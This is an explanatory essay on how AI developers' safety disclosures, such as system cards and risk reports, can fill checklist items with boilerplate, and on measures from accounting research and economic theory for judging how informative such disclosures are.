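# Boilerplate in AI Safety Disclosures and the Scores That Reward It

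## Safety disclosures and how they are scored by presence

A safety disclosure is a document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model, what dangers it found and what it did about them. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, and some laws now require them. Outside groups compare the documents, often with a checklist. The rater lists what a good disclosure should cover, marks each item as present or absent, and adds up the marks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks AI companies by how much they disclose, works roughly this way. A developer can mention everything on the list and still give the reader almost no useful information. How much that matters depends on what the disclosures are for.

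### The documents and their readers

The most familiar safety disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a short structured description of a model's intended uses, performance and data that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration defines a model card as covering a single model, and a system card as covering a whole product, which may combine several models, and the setting in which people use it. In practice, this distinction has blurred. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, treats "model card" and "system card" as synonyms. It also describes how several in-house teams and outside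 testers contribute to the document under time pressure, and how it has to be ready when the product is.

A newer kind of disclosure is the risk report, a developer's periodic or per-model statement of how much risk its models pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one under its current rules in February 2026. That *Risk Report* (2026) covered all of the company's activities, including models it ran only internally, and gave a verdict on each of four risk categories. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible". The company's own specialists draft these reports, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them, and a new one appears every three to six months. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2,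 new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the practice as a gain in transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

Both kinds of document are based on a safety framework, a standing policy in which the developer sets out which abilities it would regard as dangerous and what protections it would want if a model had them. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Much of a system card records how the company applied its framework to one model. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, for instance, it announced that it was treating them as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical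 training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level Anthropic labels CB-1. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. On that basis, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of the same model, with the biological safeguards it had already used for Claude Fable 5.

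So the first decision at stake is whether the developer should release, and with what protections. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the decisions other people make. Investors allocate capital, governments make and enforce policy, civil society groups campaign on behalf of the people a technology affects, and AI researchers plan safety and security work. A fact that is vital to one of these readers can be useless to another. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that a benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor.

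A precise number can also leave a reader's questions unanswered. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three security incidents and said that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been no other incidents.

### One test, from question to decision

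An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Written protocols leave out much of what makes an experiment work, and a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying usually needs an experienced colleague to work out why. A model that can give that help is useful to a student, but it could also remove an obstacle for somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus.

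SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, uses an evaluation of this sort called VCT. Its 322 questions cover the practical and visual knowledge that virologists learn in the lab, and leave out openly hazardous material. One pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% (±0.3 points). SecureBio had also given questions from the test to human experts, and the model outscored all of them. Without this comparison, called a human baseline, 52% would look like a mediocre result.

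A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for the task) or repeated attempts. A model asked once, without tools, may do far worse than it would for a patient user. Refusals can also lower a score, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. That is why SecureBio reported that it had seen no refusals in the VCT run, and why, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it tested several configurations of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards.

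Developers do fall short in eliciting what their models can do. In an October 2024 review of its framework's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (take several answers and keep the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (have the model reason in steps before it answers). The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. But a reader who sees only a low score, with no account of the elicitation, cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test failed to draw out its abilities.

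The last piece is the threshold, a result stated in advance at which a developer will conclude that a capability is present or that a safeguard is needed. Stating it in advance matters because a developer that has already seen the score can always set the threshold just above it.

Frameworks usually describe their thresholds in words, as with CB-1 and CB-2, so someone still has to decide which test results would meet them. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine this. The policy comes closest to a numerical threshold for automated AI research, where one trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation.

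The gap is visible in biology. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, examined the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card contained many figures. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, and asked what higher number would have changed the company's mind.

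### Counting what is there

A presence indicator is a yes-or-no scoring item that gives a point if a document discloses a listed item. The presence score is the share of those items that a document or developer satisfies:

score = (1/N) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

Here N is the number of items on the list, and xᵢ is 1 if the developer disclosed item i and 0 if it did not. A developer that discloses 15 of 20 items scores 15/20, or 0.75. Each disclosed item adds the same amount to the score, however much the developer writes about it.

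Some items in the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues can be scored by presence alone, such as whether a model report states the number of questions in an evaluation. Others require judgment, such as whether the report describes the elicitation "in sufficient detail", because somebody has to decide what is sufficient. The checklist covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues make clear that a developer could satisfy all of it with a badly designed test.

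Judging a document's adequacy means deciding whether it contains enough for a reader to assess the risk. This takes an expert who reads the whole document and is willing to defend an opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, made this kind of judgment in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its reviewers read an unredacted version of the report and found the evidence generally clear, but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

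Suppose a rater's list includes the item "The developer discloses an evaluation of whether the model can help with laboratory troubleshooting." The two invented passages below are examples of what a developer might write in response.

> Before release, we tested the model's ability to assist with laboratory work, including troubleshooting. We found the risk acceptable.

> We gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions about failed virology experiments, and it answered 38% correctly. On the same questions, 24 working virologists averaged 45%. Before testing the model, we had decided to add stronger safeguards if it reached that score. We used a version of the model without refusal training, had it reason step by step, and counted its most common answer in ten tries.

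Both earn the point. In each case xᵢ = 1, and the two developers come out level.

Someone deciding whether to trust the release is in a very different position with each disclosure. The number of questions, for example, affects how precise the score is. A score of 38% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind is plausibly between 31% and 45%. The top of that range reaches the threshold, and a cautious regulator might want more questions before accepting the result. With only 50 questions, the range would have been about 25% to 51%, and the regulator could have concluded very little from the test.

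The reader can also object to the test's set-up. The testers gave the model no web search, which a real user would have. And the average virologist may be the wrong standard, since a model somewhat worse than an expert could still greatly help a novice. These are good objections, and a critic can raise them because the developer described the test. With the shorter passage, a critic can only ask how the developer knows.

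### Missing, empty and wrong

Disclosures can also fail by leaving items out. In a 2024 survey of the field, NTIA found that Google's model card for PaLM 2 lacked detail about the training data, and that Google had released no card for Bard, the chat service built on it. Presence scoring handles such omissions well because a missing item gets a zero that everyone can see.

Sometimes the developer mentions the item without saying anything substantive about it. NTIA's survey includes two contrasting disclosures from Meta. For its first LLaMA model, Meta broke down the training data by source, including 67% from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, it said only that it used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" and that none of the data came from Meta's own products or services. A lenient rater checking whether Meta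 describes its training data sources could say yes for both models. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it.

Sometimes a developer reports an item at length but gets it wrong. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report may be an example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That point remains in dispute. The reviewers reached their view with access to a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some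 of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A rater working from the public text alone would have had little chance of finding such an error, under any scoring rule.

The empty mention is different because a rater can spot it without private data or special access, and crediting it is the worst fault of presence scoring. Anyone who compares the two invented passages can see which developer has given them information, but the rater must still score both as 1.

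## What makes a statement boilerplate, and how researchers measure it

Boilerplate is text that could appear unchanged in many organisations' documents. One test is whether another developer, with a quite different model and different test results, could publish the sentence under its own name without saying anything false. For example, "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release" could go into almost any system card, but "The model answered 38% of the virology questions correctly" is not boilerplate because another model would almost certainly have got a different score.

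US regulators apply much the same test to companies. Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies' annual reports to list risk factors, which are statements of what could harm the business. The SEC tells companies to avoid risk factors that could apply to any firm. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes an SEC reviewer's response to a report from Eagle Materials, a supplier of building materials. The company had warned that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer called the warning "too broad and generic" and asked, in effect, what made this a risk for Eagle Materials in particular.

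Researchers who want to count boilerplate in thousands of documents need a definition that a computer can apply. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, define boilerplate as "standardized disclosure that is so prevalent that it is unlikely to ...". This covers only text that many firms already use, so it would miss a newly written platitude. It also assumes that common text tells the reader little. Some standard text turns out to be informative, so it is safer to treat informativeness, meaning how far a statement should change what a reader believes or decides, as a separate question.

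### Vague, repeated, long, redacted or false

A statement can be vague without being boilerplate. "After the trouble with the second virology run, we made some changes to the prompts" doesn't explain the trouble or the changes, but no other developer could publish it. Boilerplate can also be precise. Many US companies include a standard notice that their forward-looking statements fall under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The notice cites a specific law, but it is the same in one filing after another. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper on US risk factors, measures non-specific language and standardised language separately and reports a correlation of only 22% between them, so measuring one tells a researcher little about the other.

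A company can repeat a disclosure every year without it being boilerplate. In 2007 Williams Controls, which made parts for heavy trucks, disclosed that the soil and groundwater at its plant in Portland, Oregon, were contaminated. That statement was specific to the company, which could fairly repeat it every year until somebody cleaned up the site. Repetition becomes suspicious when the text stays the same after the facts have changed.

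A long document does not necessarily contain a high share of boilerplate. In a working-paper version of their article, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found a weak negative correlation (−11%) between the share of boilerplate in an annual report and the length of the rest of the report. This may be partly arithmetic, since the same few standard sentences make up a smaller share of a longer report.

Readers can see that information is missing when a developer openly redacts a passage, but boilerplate obscures the omission by putting general text in its place. Boilerplate also differs from false statements, which can be very specific. It is usually true because so little could happen that would make it false, which is a large part of its appeal to cautious lawyers.

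### Counting names, dates and quantities

Hope and colleagues measure specificity, which is how far a text refers to particular names, quantities, dates and conditions. They run each company's risk factors through software that recognises names in text, and calculate:

specificity = (number of specific names and quantities) / (number of words)

The software looks for seven kinds of item: persons, locations, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Across 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011, the average was about five such items per 100 words (0.054 per word).

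Here are two invented sentences from system cards.

> We tested the model thoroughly with outside experts before release and found the risk acceptable.

> In May 2026, Fernhill Labs gave the model 200 virology questions, and it answered 38% correctly.

The first sentence has 15 words. It mentions outside experts but does not name them, and it gives no date or percentage. Its specificity is 0/15 = 0.

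The second sentence has 16 words and three items that count: a date (May 2026), an organisation (Fernhill Labs) and a percentage (38%). If each item counts once, however many words it takes up, specificity is 3/16, or about 0.19. That is more than three times the average for risk factors. Hope and colleagues also remove filler words before counting in the main version of their measure. Without "in", "the", "and" and "it", the sentence has 12 words, so its specificity rises to 3/12, or 0.25.

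The 200 adds nothing to the score, because a plain count is not one of the seven kinds of item. This is a serious weakness for system cards, because a reader would care more about the number of questions than the name of the lab. A description of elicitation such as "We let the model try each question ten times and kept its best answer" also has a specificity of zero. A programmer could easily extend the software to pick up plain numbers, but getting it to recognise a useful description of a method would be harder.

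To check the measure against human judgment, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate how specific 95 companies' risk factors were. They received 94 responses, and the correlation between the students' ratings and the software's scores was 0.51. The scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.51² ≈ 0.26), which is respectable for such a crude count. But the students rated specificity, so their answers do not show whether they found the specific text more useful.

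### Looking for phrases that many firms share

Lang and Stice-Lawrence look for text that companies have in common. They studied English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies outside the United States, using runs of four words. Writers on the same topic seldom hit on identical phrases by chance, which is also why software can detect plagiarism this way. Their rule works as follows:

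1. Split each report into sentences and list every run of four consecutive words within a sentence.
2. For each country, keep only the runs that appear in at least 30% of the reports, or at least five times per report on average.
3. Flag every sentence that contains a run found in at least 60% of the reports from the company's home country.
4. Unflag any sentence that contains a run found in more than 80% of that country's reports, or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries together.

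They then calculate:

boilerplate = 100 × (words in flagged sentences) / (words in the report)

The fourth step excludes the most common phrases because Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that many of them were harmless expressions, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulators require. In the working-paper version, they applied the rule, without the 75% limit, to 87,608 reports from 42 countries. On average, about 7% of the words were in boilerplate sentences.

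The limits are somewhat arbitrary. A phrase counts as boilerplate if it appears in 70% of a country's reports, but not if it appears in 85%. This matters little with thousands of reports, but it would matter a great deal for AI, where few companies publish system cards. If a researcher treated ten developers' cards as the whole collection, a phrase would count as boilerplate only if it appeared in six or seven of them, and it would stop counting once an eighth developer adopted it.

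The method can also miss boilerplate. Taken literally, the fourth step doesn't count a sentence full of stock phrases as boilerplate if it includes "as a result of", and a company can reword its sentences to avoid detection. The rule also counts whole sentences as boilerplate, even if they contain useful figures. Lang and Stice-Lawrence checked this last problem by not counting sentences with potentially informative numbers as boilerplate, and their conclusions held.

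*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* uses a variant based on three-word phrases that are common within an industry. A sentence counts as standardised if it contains at least ten of these phrases, or if they make up at least 10% of its three-word phrases. This is stricter for long sentences, but one common phrase is still enough in a sentence of twelve words or fewer.

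### Comparing a text with last year's, or with its own summary

A third measure compares a company with itself. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, studied the section of a US annual report in which managers explain the year's results. They wanted to know how much it had changed since the previous report. Their measure builds on cosine similarity:

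similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are lists of how often each word appears in the two texts. A · B is the sum of the products of the two counts for each word, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A. The similarity is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. The amount of change is 1 minus the similarity.

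"The risk is low" and "The risk is high" share three words, so A · B = 3. Each has four words that appear once, so ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are both √4 = 2. The similarity is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75, and the change is 0.25. Brown and Tucker refine this measure by giving less weight to very common words. They also adjust for length, because two long documents are more likely to share any given word.

Companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote the section more, which suggests that the measure reflects real changes. But it ignores word order, so "The new model is safer than the old model" and "The old model is safer than the new model" have a similarity of exactly 1. In a long document, reversing one conclusion would barely change the score. Brown and Tucker treat unchanged text as potentially uninformative when it follows significant changes at the firm. However, a developer that tests two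 models in the same way has good reason to describe the method in the same words, which also helps readers compare the models.

The fourth measure uses a language model. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarise companies' disclosures and looked at how much shorter the summaries were:

bloat = 1 − (length of summary) / (length of original)

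Bloat is the share of a text's length that a model removes when summarising it, so a 10,000-word section that shrinks to 3,000 words has a bloat of 0.7. Rewording boilerplate helps a company less on this measure, since a summariser can condense a platitude however it is phrased. But the result depends on the model and its instructions. A summary for general readers might well leave out how many attempts the testers allowed, and the measure would then count that detail as padding. The measure also misses short boilerplate such as "We found the risk acceptable", which has almost no bloat because a summary can hardly shorten it.

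### Hard cases

Suppose ten developers all write, "We will delay release if the model reaches this threshold and our safeguards are not ready." The sentence is boilerplate because any developer could copy it, whatever its model and test results. But publishing it is still a promise, and critics can hold the developer to it. Similarly, lawyers call the standard clauses at the end of a contract boilerplate, and courts enforce them. A presence indicator suits this sort of sentence well because the main thing to find out is whether the developer made the commitment. The promise's value still depends on how clearly the developer has defined the threshold.

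A precise detail can have the reverse problem. Consider this sentence:

> Our London team began this card on 3 March 2026 and finished on 9 May 2026.

This sentence has 16 words, one location and two dates, so its specificity is 3/16, the same as for the sentence about Fernhill Labs. With filler words removed, it scores slightly higher than that sentence (3/11, or 0.27, against 0.25). It is not boilerplate, since no other developer could use it, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the model is dangerous. It might help a reader who suspects the company rushed the document, so even here the value of the detail depends on what the reader wants to know.

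A 300-page system card full of test results might justify the model's release with one sentence: "On balance, we believe that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risks." At 400 words a page, those 12 words are 0.01% of the document. Removing them would barely change the results of all four measures, because the measures describe the text as a whole.

The sentence is boilerplate, but whether that matters depends on the other 300 pages. If the developer explained earlier which results would have stopped the release, and showed that the model fell short of them, the sentence only sums up an argument that the reader can check. Without that explanation, the reader has hundreds of figures and no way to tell whether they support the conclusion. Mowshowitz made this kind of complaint about the Claude Mythos 5.2 card when he asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Such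 complaints are a reason to examine the most important claims one at a time, even when the average score is good.

The last case is a redaction with a reason:

> We have removed two paragraphs here. They describe how testers got past the biological safeguards, and publishing them would help others do the same.

This is not boilerplate, because the reader learns how much is missing, what it is about and why the developer withheld it. The reader can also ask for an attestation, a statement in which an outside party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it found. By contrast, "We have withheld some information for security reasons" would fit almost any document, and a developer could use it to justify withholding almost anything.

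Specificity scores can be unfair to a developer that redacts openly, because cutting names and figures tends to lower its score. A developer that replaced the same passages with general remarks would lose the same names and figures, and its readers would not know that anything was missing. Some generic text probably does hide secrets this way. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spend more on research, and so have more to keep from competitors, disclose less specific risk factors.

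### Relevance and truth

None of these measures can establish whether a detail is relevant. In 2015, investors sued the online retailer Wayfair because its risk factors discussed competition without naming its competitor Overstock. Adding that name once to a 5,000-word section would have raised specificity by about 0.0002, and so would naming the city where Wayfair has its head office. A rater would have to know something about the business to see why only the competitor's name mattered.

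The measures cannot detect falsehood either. Changing the 38% in the Fernhill sentence to 18% leaves its specificity at 3/16. Hope and colleagues acknowledge this limit by assuming that companies may withhold specific details but do not publish misleading ones. That assumption is easier to accept for securities filings, where false statements can lead to lawsuits, than for a document that a developer publishes voluntarily.

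An advantage of specific claims, as Hope and colleagues also point out, is that people can check them afterwards. A journalist who doubted the Fernhill sentence could ask the lab whether it ran the test in May and what the model scored. The sentence about "outside experts" doesn't identify anyone the journalist could contact.

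## Why a full score can carry almost no information

A reader can judge how informative a statement is by comparing how likely the developer would be to publish it if the model were dangerous with how likely if the model were safe. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the statement should barely change the reader's mind, even if it is full of names and dates.

### Two statements worth one point each

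Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a formula. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before × P(statement | dangerous) / P(statement | safe)

P(statement | dangerous) is the probability that the developer would publish the statement if the model had the dangerous capability, and P(statement | safe) is the probability if the model did not. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how informative the statement is. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news neutral if it is equally likely in every case. The ratio is then 1, and the news does not change a reader's beliefs, whatever they were.

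Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, which is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The system card includes a generic reassurance: "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities and found the risk acceptable." The reader thinks the developer would publish this with probability 0.90 if the model had the capability and 0.95 if it did not. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.237, so the reader's estimate falls to 0.237/1.237, or about 19%.

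Suppose the card instead reports that the model scored below a threshold the developer had stated in advance, in a test with strong elicitation. A model with the capability would score that low with probability 0.10, and a model without it with probability 0.80. The odds that the model has the capability are now 0.25 × 0.10/0.80 ≈ 0.031, a chance of about 3%. Both statements earn the developer one point, but a regulator who demands extra safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 10% would demand them after reading the reassurance and not after reading the test result.

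The result is informative largely because of the elicitation and the threshold. With weak elicitation, a capable model might score below the threshold 70% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time, so the result would lower the chance that the model is capable only to about 16%. If the card does not describe the elicitation, and the reader considers strong and weak elicitation equally likely, the chance falls to about 10%. One sentence saying that the elicitation was strong would lower it to 3%, although that sentence might score zero on the specificity measure of Hope and colleagues. If the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score, capable and incapable models would both almost always fall below it, and the chance would stay at about 20%.

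A missing reassurance is more informative than the reassurance itself. In the example, the developer omits the reassurance with probability 0.10 if the model has the capability and 0.05 if it does not, so an omission should raise the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 33%. This favours presence scoring, but the developer would omit the reassurance only 6% of the time.

Many reassurances together are also weak evidence. If 20 of them were independent evidence about the same capability, the combined ratio would be (0.90/0.95)²⁰ ≈ 0.34, and the chance would fall to about 8%. But a developer that writes one reassurance out of habit will probably write the other 19 out of habit too, so they add almost nothing to the first.

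Readers will disagree about the probabilities, partly because they trust developers to different degrees. Someone who has watched a developer hold back dangerous models might think that developer would publish the reassurance only 30% of the time if the model had the capability. The same generic sentence would lower that reader's estimate of the chance that the model has the capability to about 7%. In that case, the information comes from the developer's record, which a presence indicator does not measure.

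### Why a developer would choose the generic statement

The two statements show that a high score and useful information can come apart. Whether they do in practice depends on what developers choose to write. The argument that they will choose generic text has four premises:

1. The rater gives the same point for any statement on the item.
2. A generic statement costs the developer less than a specific one, in work, secrecy and legal risk.
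3. Developers care about their scores.
4. Readers do not penalise vagueness enough to make up for the difference in cost.

If all four hold, generic text is the cheapest way to raise a score, and scores can rise while readers learn nothing new.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises combine. Suppose a generic statement costs the developer 1 unit, a specific one costs 8, and the extra trust readers give the specific statement is worth 4 units to the developer. The table gives the developer's net benefit from each choice.

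| Choice | No score | Point worth 5 | Point worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generic statement | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| Specific statement | −4 | 1 | 6 |

The developer writes the generic statement if there is a score and nothing if there isn't. Doubling the value of the point doesn't give it a reason to write the specific statement instead, because both statements earn the point. It will be specific only if readers' extra trust is worth more than the extra cost of 7. So making a presence score more prominent can get developers to cover more items, but it gives them no reason to cover those items better.

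In this example, no developer replaces a specific statement with a generic one to raise its score, so at worst readers learn nothing from the higher scores. Readers could end up with less information if covering the list took developers' effort away from something more useful.

### Effort that moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

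In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one can make effort on another more costly. When the employer can measure only the first task, and the worker does not mind risk, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. Each extra unit of effort on the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one by k units.

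If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1, far below the measured task's value of 4. If k is 0.8, the best reward is −0.8, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. A negative k means that work on one task makes the other easier. If k is −0.5, the best reward rises to 7.

For a system card, the measured task is covering the items on a rater's list. The unmeasured tasks include designing a hard test, eliciting the model's full ability and explaining what the results mean. The same teams often do all of this shortly before a product launch, so writing a paragraph for every item leaves less time for better tests. This suggests that k is positive. For some items, though, k is probably negative. For example, a developer that recruits virologists so that it can report a human baseline can also ask them what score would be worrying.

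Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is sometimes best not to reward a task, even when it can be measured. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but may find it hard to specify or measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, because a bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. This works only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Safety researchers may well do so, since many want to run good tests whether or not anyone scores the write-up.

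Research on sales staff gives the theory some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents on commission when individual performance was hard to measure. It is uncertain how far this applies to safety disclosures, because a rater does not employ the developer or set its pay. The developer also has its own reasons to test its models well, including the harm a dangerous release would do to its business.

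### A measure that people aim for

Goodhart's law is a broader warning about rewarding a measure. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on British monetary policy (reprinted 1984), the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The law's best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

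Bayes' rule shows how a presence indicator could lose almost all of its information. Suppose half of all developers test their models carefully. Before anyone scores system cards, 90% of the careful developers and 30% of the careless ones mention a human baseline, so a reader who sees the mention should put the chance that the developer is careful at 75%. Then a rater adds human baselines to a list, and the figures rise to 98% and 95%. The share of all developers that mention a baseline rises from 60% to about 97%, and each of them earns the point, but a reader who sees the mention should now put the chance that the developer is careful at only 51%.

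The damage is not always this severe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

One analysis examines whether a measure still tracks its goal among the candidates that score highest on it. If the measure's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large errors are more common, the correlation among the top candidates can become negative, so that choosing a higher scorer gives a worse result. In that case, the analysis suggests that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking out roughly the top half. Picking out the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

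For a presence score, G would be how informative the document is, and a large error would occur when a document covers every item with generic text. Nobody knows how common such errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results also concern selection among candidates that do not adapt to the measure, whereas a developer that writes to satisfy the list creates the error on purpose.

A measure can also stop distinguishing between developers because they have all improved. If every careless developer in the example had started to run proper human baselines, the indicator would still not distinguish between developers, but readers would be much better off. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative as people pursue it but they still reach the goal. When nearly every developer earns a point, a rater has to read their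 disclosures to find out whether they have improved.

### Items that ask for a fact

The first premise does not hold for every item. If the item is "the number of questions in the evaluation", a developer can't earn the point by writing that it tested the model thoroughly. It has to give the number, so a disclosure that earns the point contains that information.

Items like this change the developer's choice. In the earlier table, the generic statement would no longer earn the point. If the point is worth 5, the developer's best option would then be the specific statement, with a payoff of 1. Much of the argument against presence scoring is therefore an argument against loosely worded items.

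Rewording a checklist's questions can only partly solve this problem. A rater can ask how many attempts the testers allowed for each question, but a low number may be reasonable in one test and a serious flaw in another. A developer can still earn every point with a badly designed test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge about their own checklist.

### What specific statements cost

The second premise is weakest when the developer has already run a good test, because it has the results and can add the number of questions to a system card in a few minutes. A developer that has not run the test, or has run it badly, has much more work to do before it can report anything. Generic statements are therefore most attractive to the developers with the least to report, and these are the developers it is most important for a score to identify.

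Even a careful developer may have a competitive reason to avoid specific statements. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival may also take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

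A score rewards reporting. In Ding's model, over part of its range, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. An observer who only counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would miss the second effect. Ding has no data on how often this happens, but gives one example of a developer reacting to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. Warnings in the model contain no performance figures. A system card with detailed scores would presumably give rivals more information, although it is hard to see how they would benefit from learning that the developer set its threshold before the test.

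Legal risk is less straightforward. A specific figure can turn out to be wrong, but critics can also hold a developer to a generic promise, which may make the promise informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains how warranties do this. A carmaker may find it hard to prove that its cars are well built, but everyone can see when one breaks down. A full warranty would cost the maker of a bad car a lot, so buyers can rely on it without knowing anything about engineering, even if the wording is the same for every car.

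The earlier promise to delay release if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready could work in a similar way. If a developer with a dangerous model would hesitate to publish that promise, publishing it is evidence. But outsiders have to be able to tell when the developer breaks the promise, and breaking it has to have serious consequences for the developer. Outsiders often can't tell, because the developer usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. "We are committed to responsible release" is even weaker evidence, because people could argue indefinitely about whether the developer had kept to it.

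Fear of lawsuits can also make documents longer without making them clearer. Grossman argues that if buyers can sue over any relevant fact a seller omits, the seller will disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and buyers will struggle to find what matters.

### Whether developers care

A developer may rewrite its system card to please a rater, even though customers mostly want a model that is capable and affordable. Companies have changed their risk factor disclosures after SEC reviewers queried them, and AI developers have released information in response to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If a developer ignored its score, that score would be more trustworthy, since nobody would have written the document to earn points.

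### Sceptical readers

Economic theory gives a strong reason to doubt the fourth premise. If readers assume the worst whenever a developer is vague, being vague hurts the developer, so developers will give details even without a score. Economists call this unravelling.

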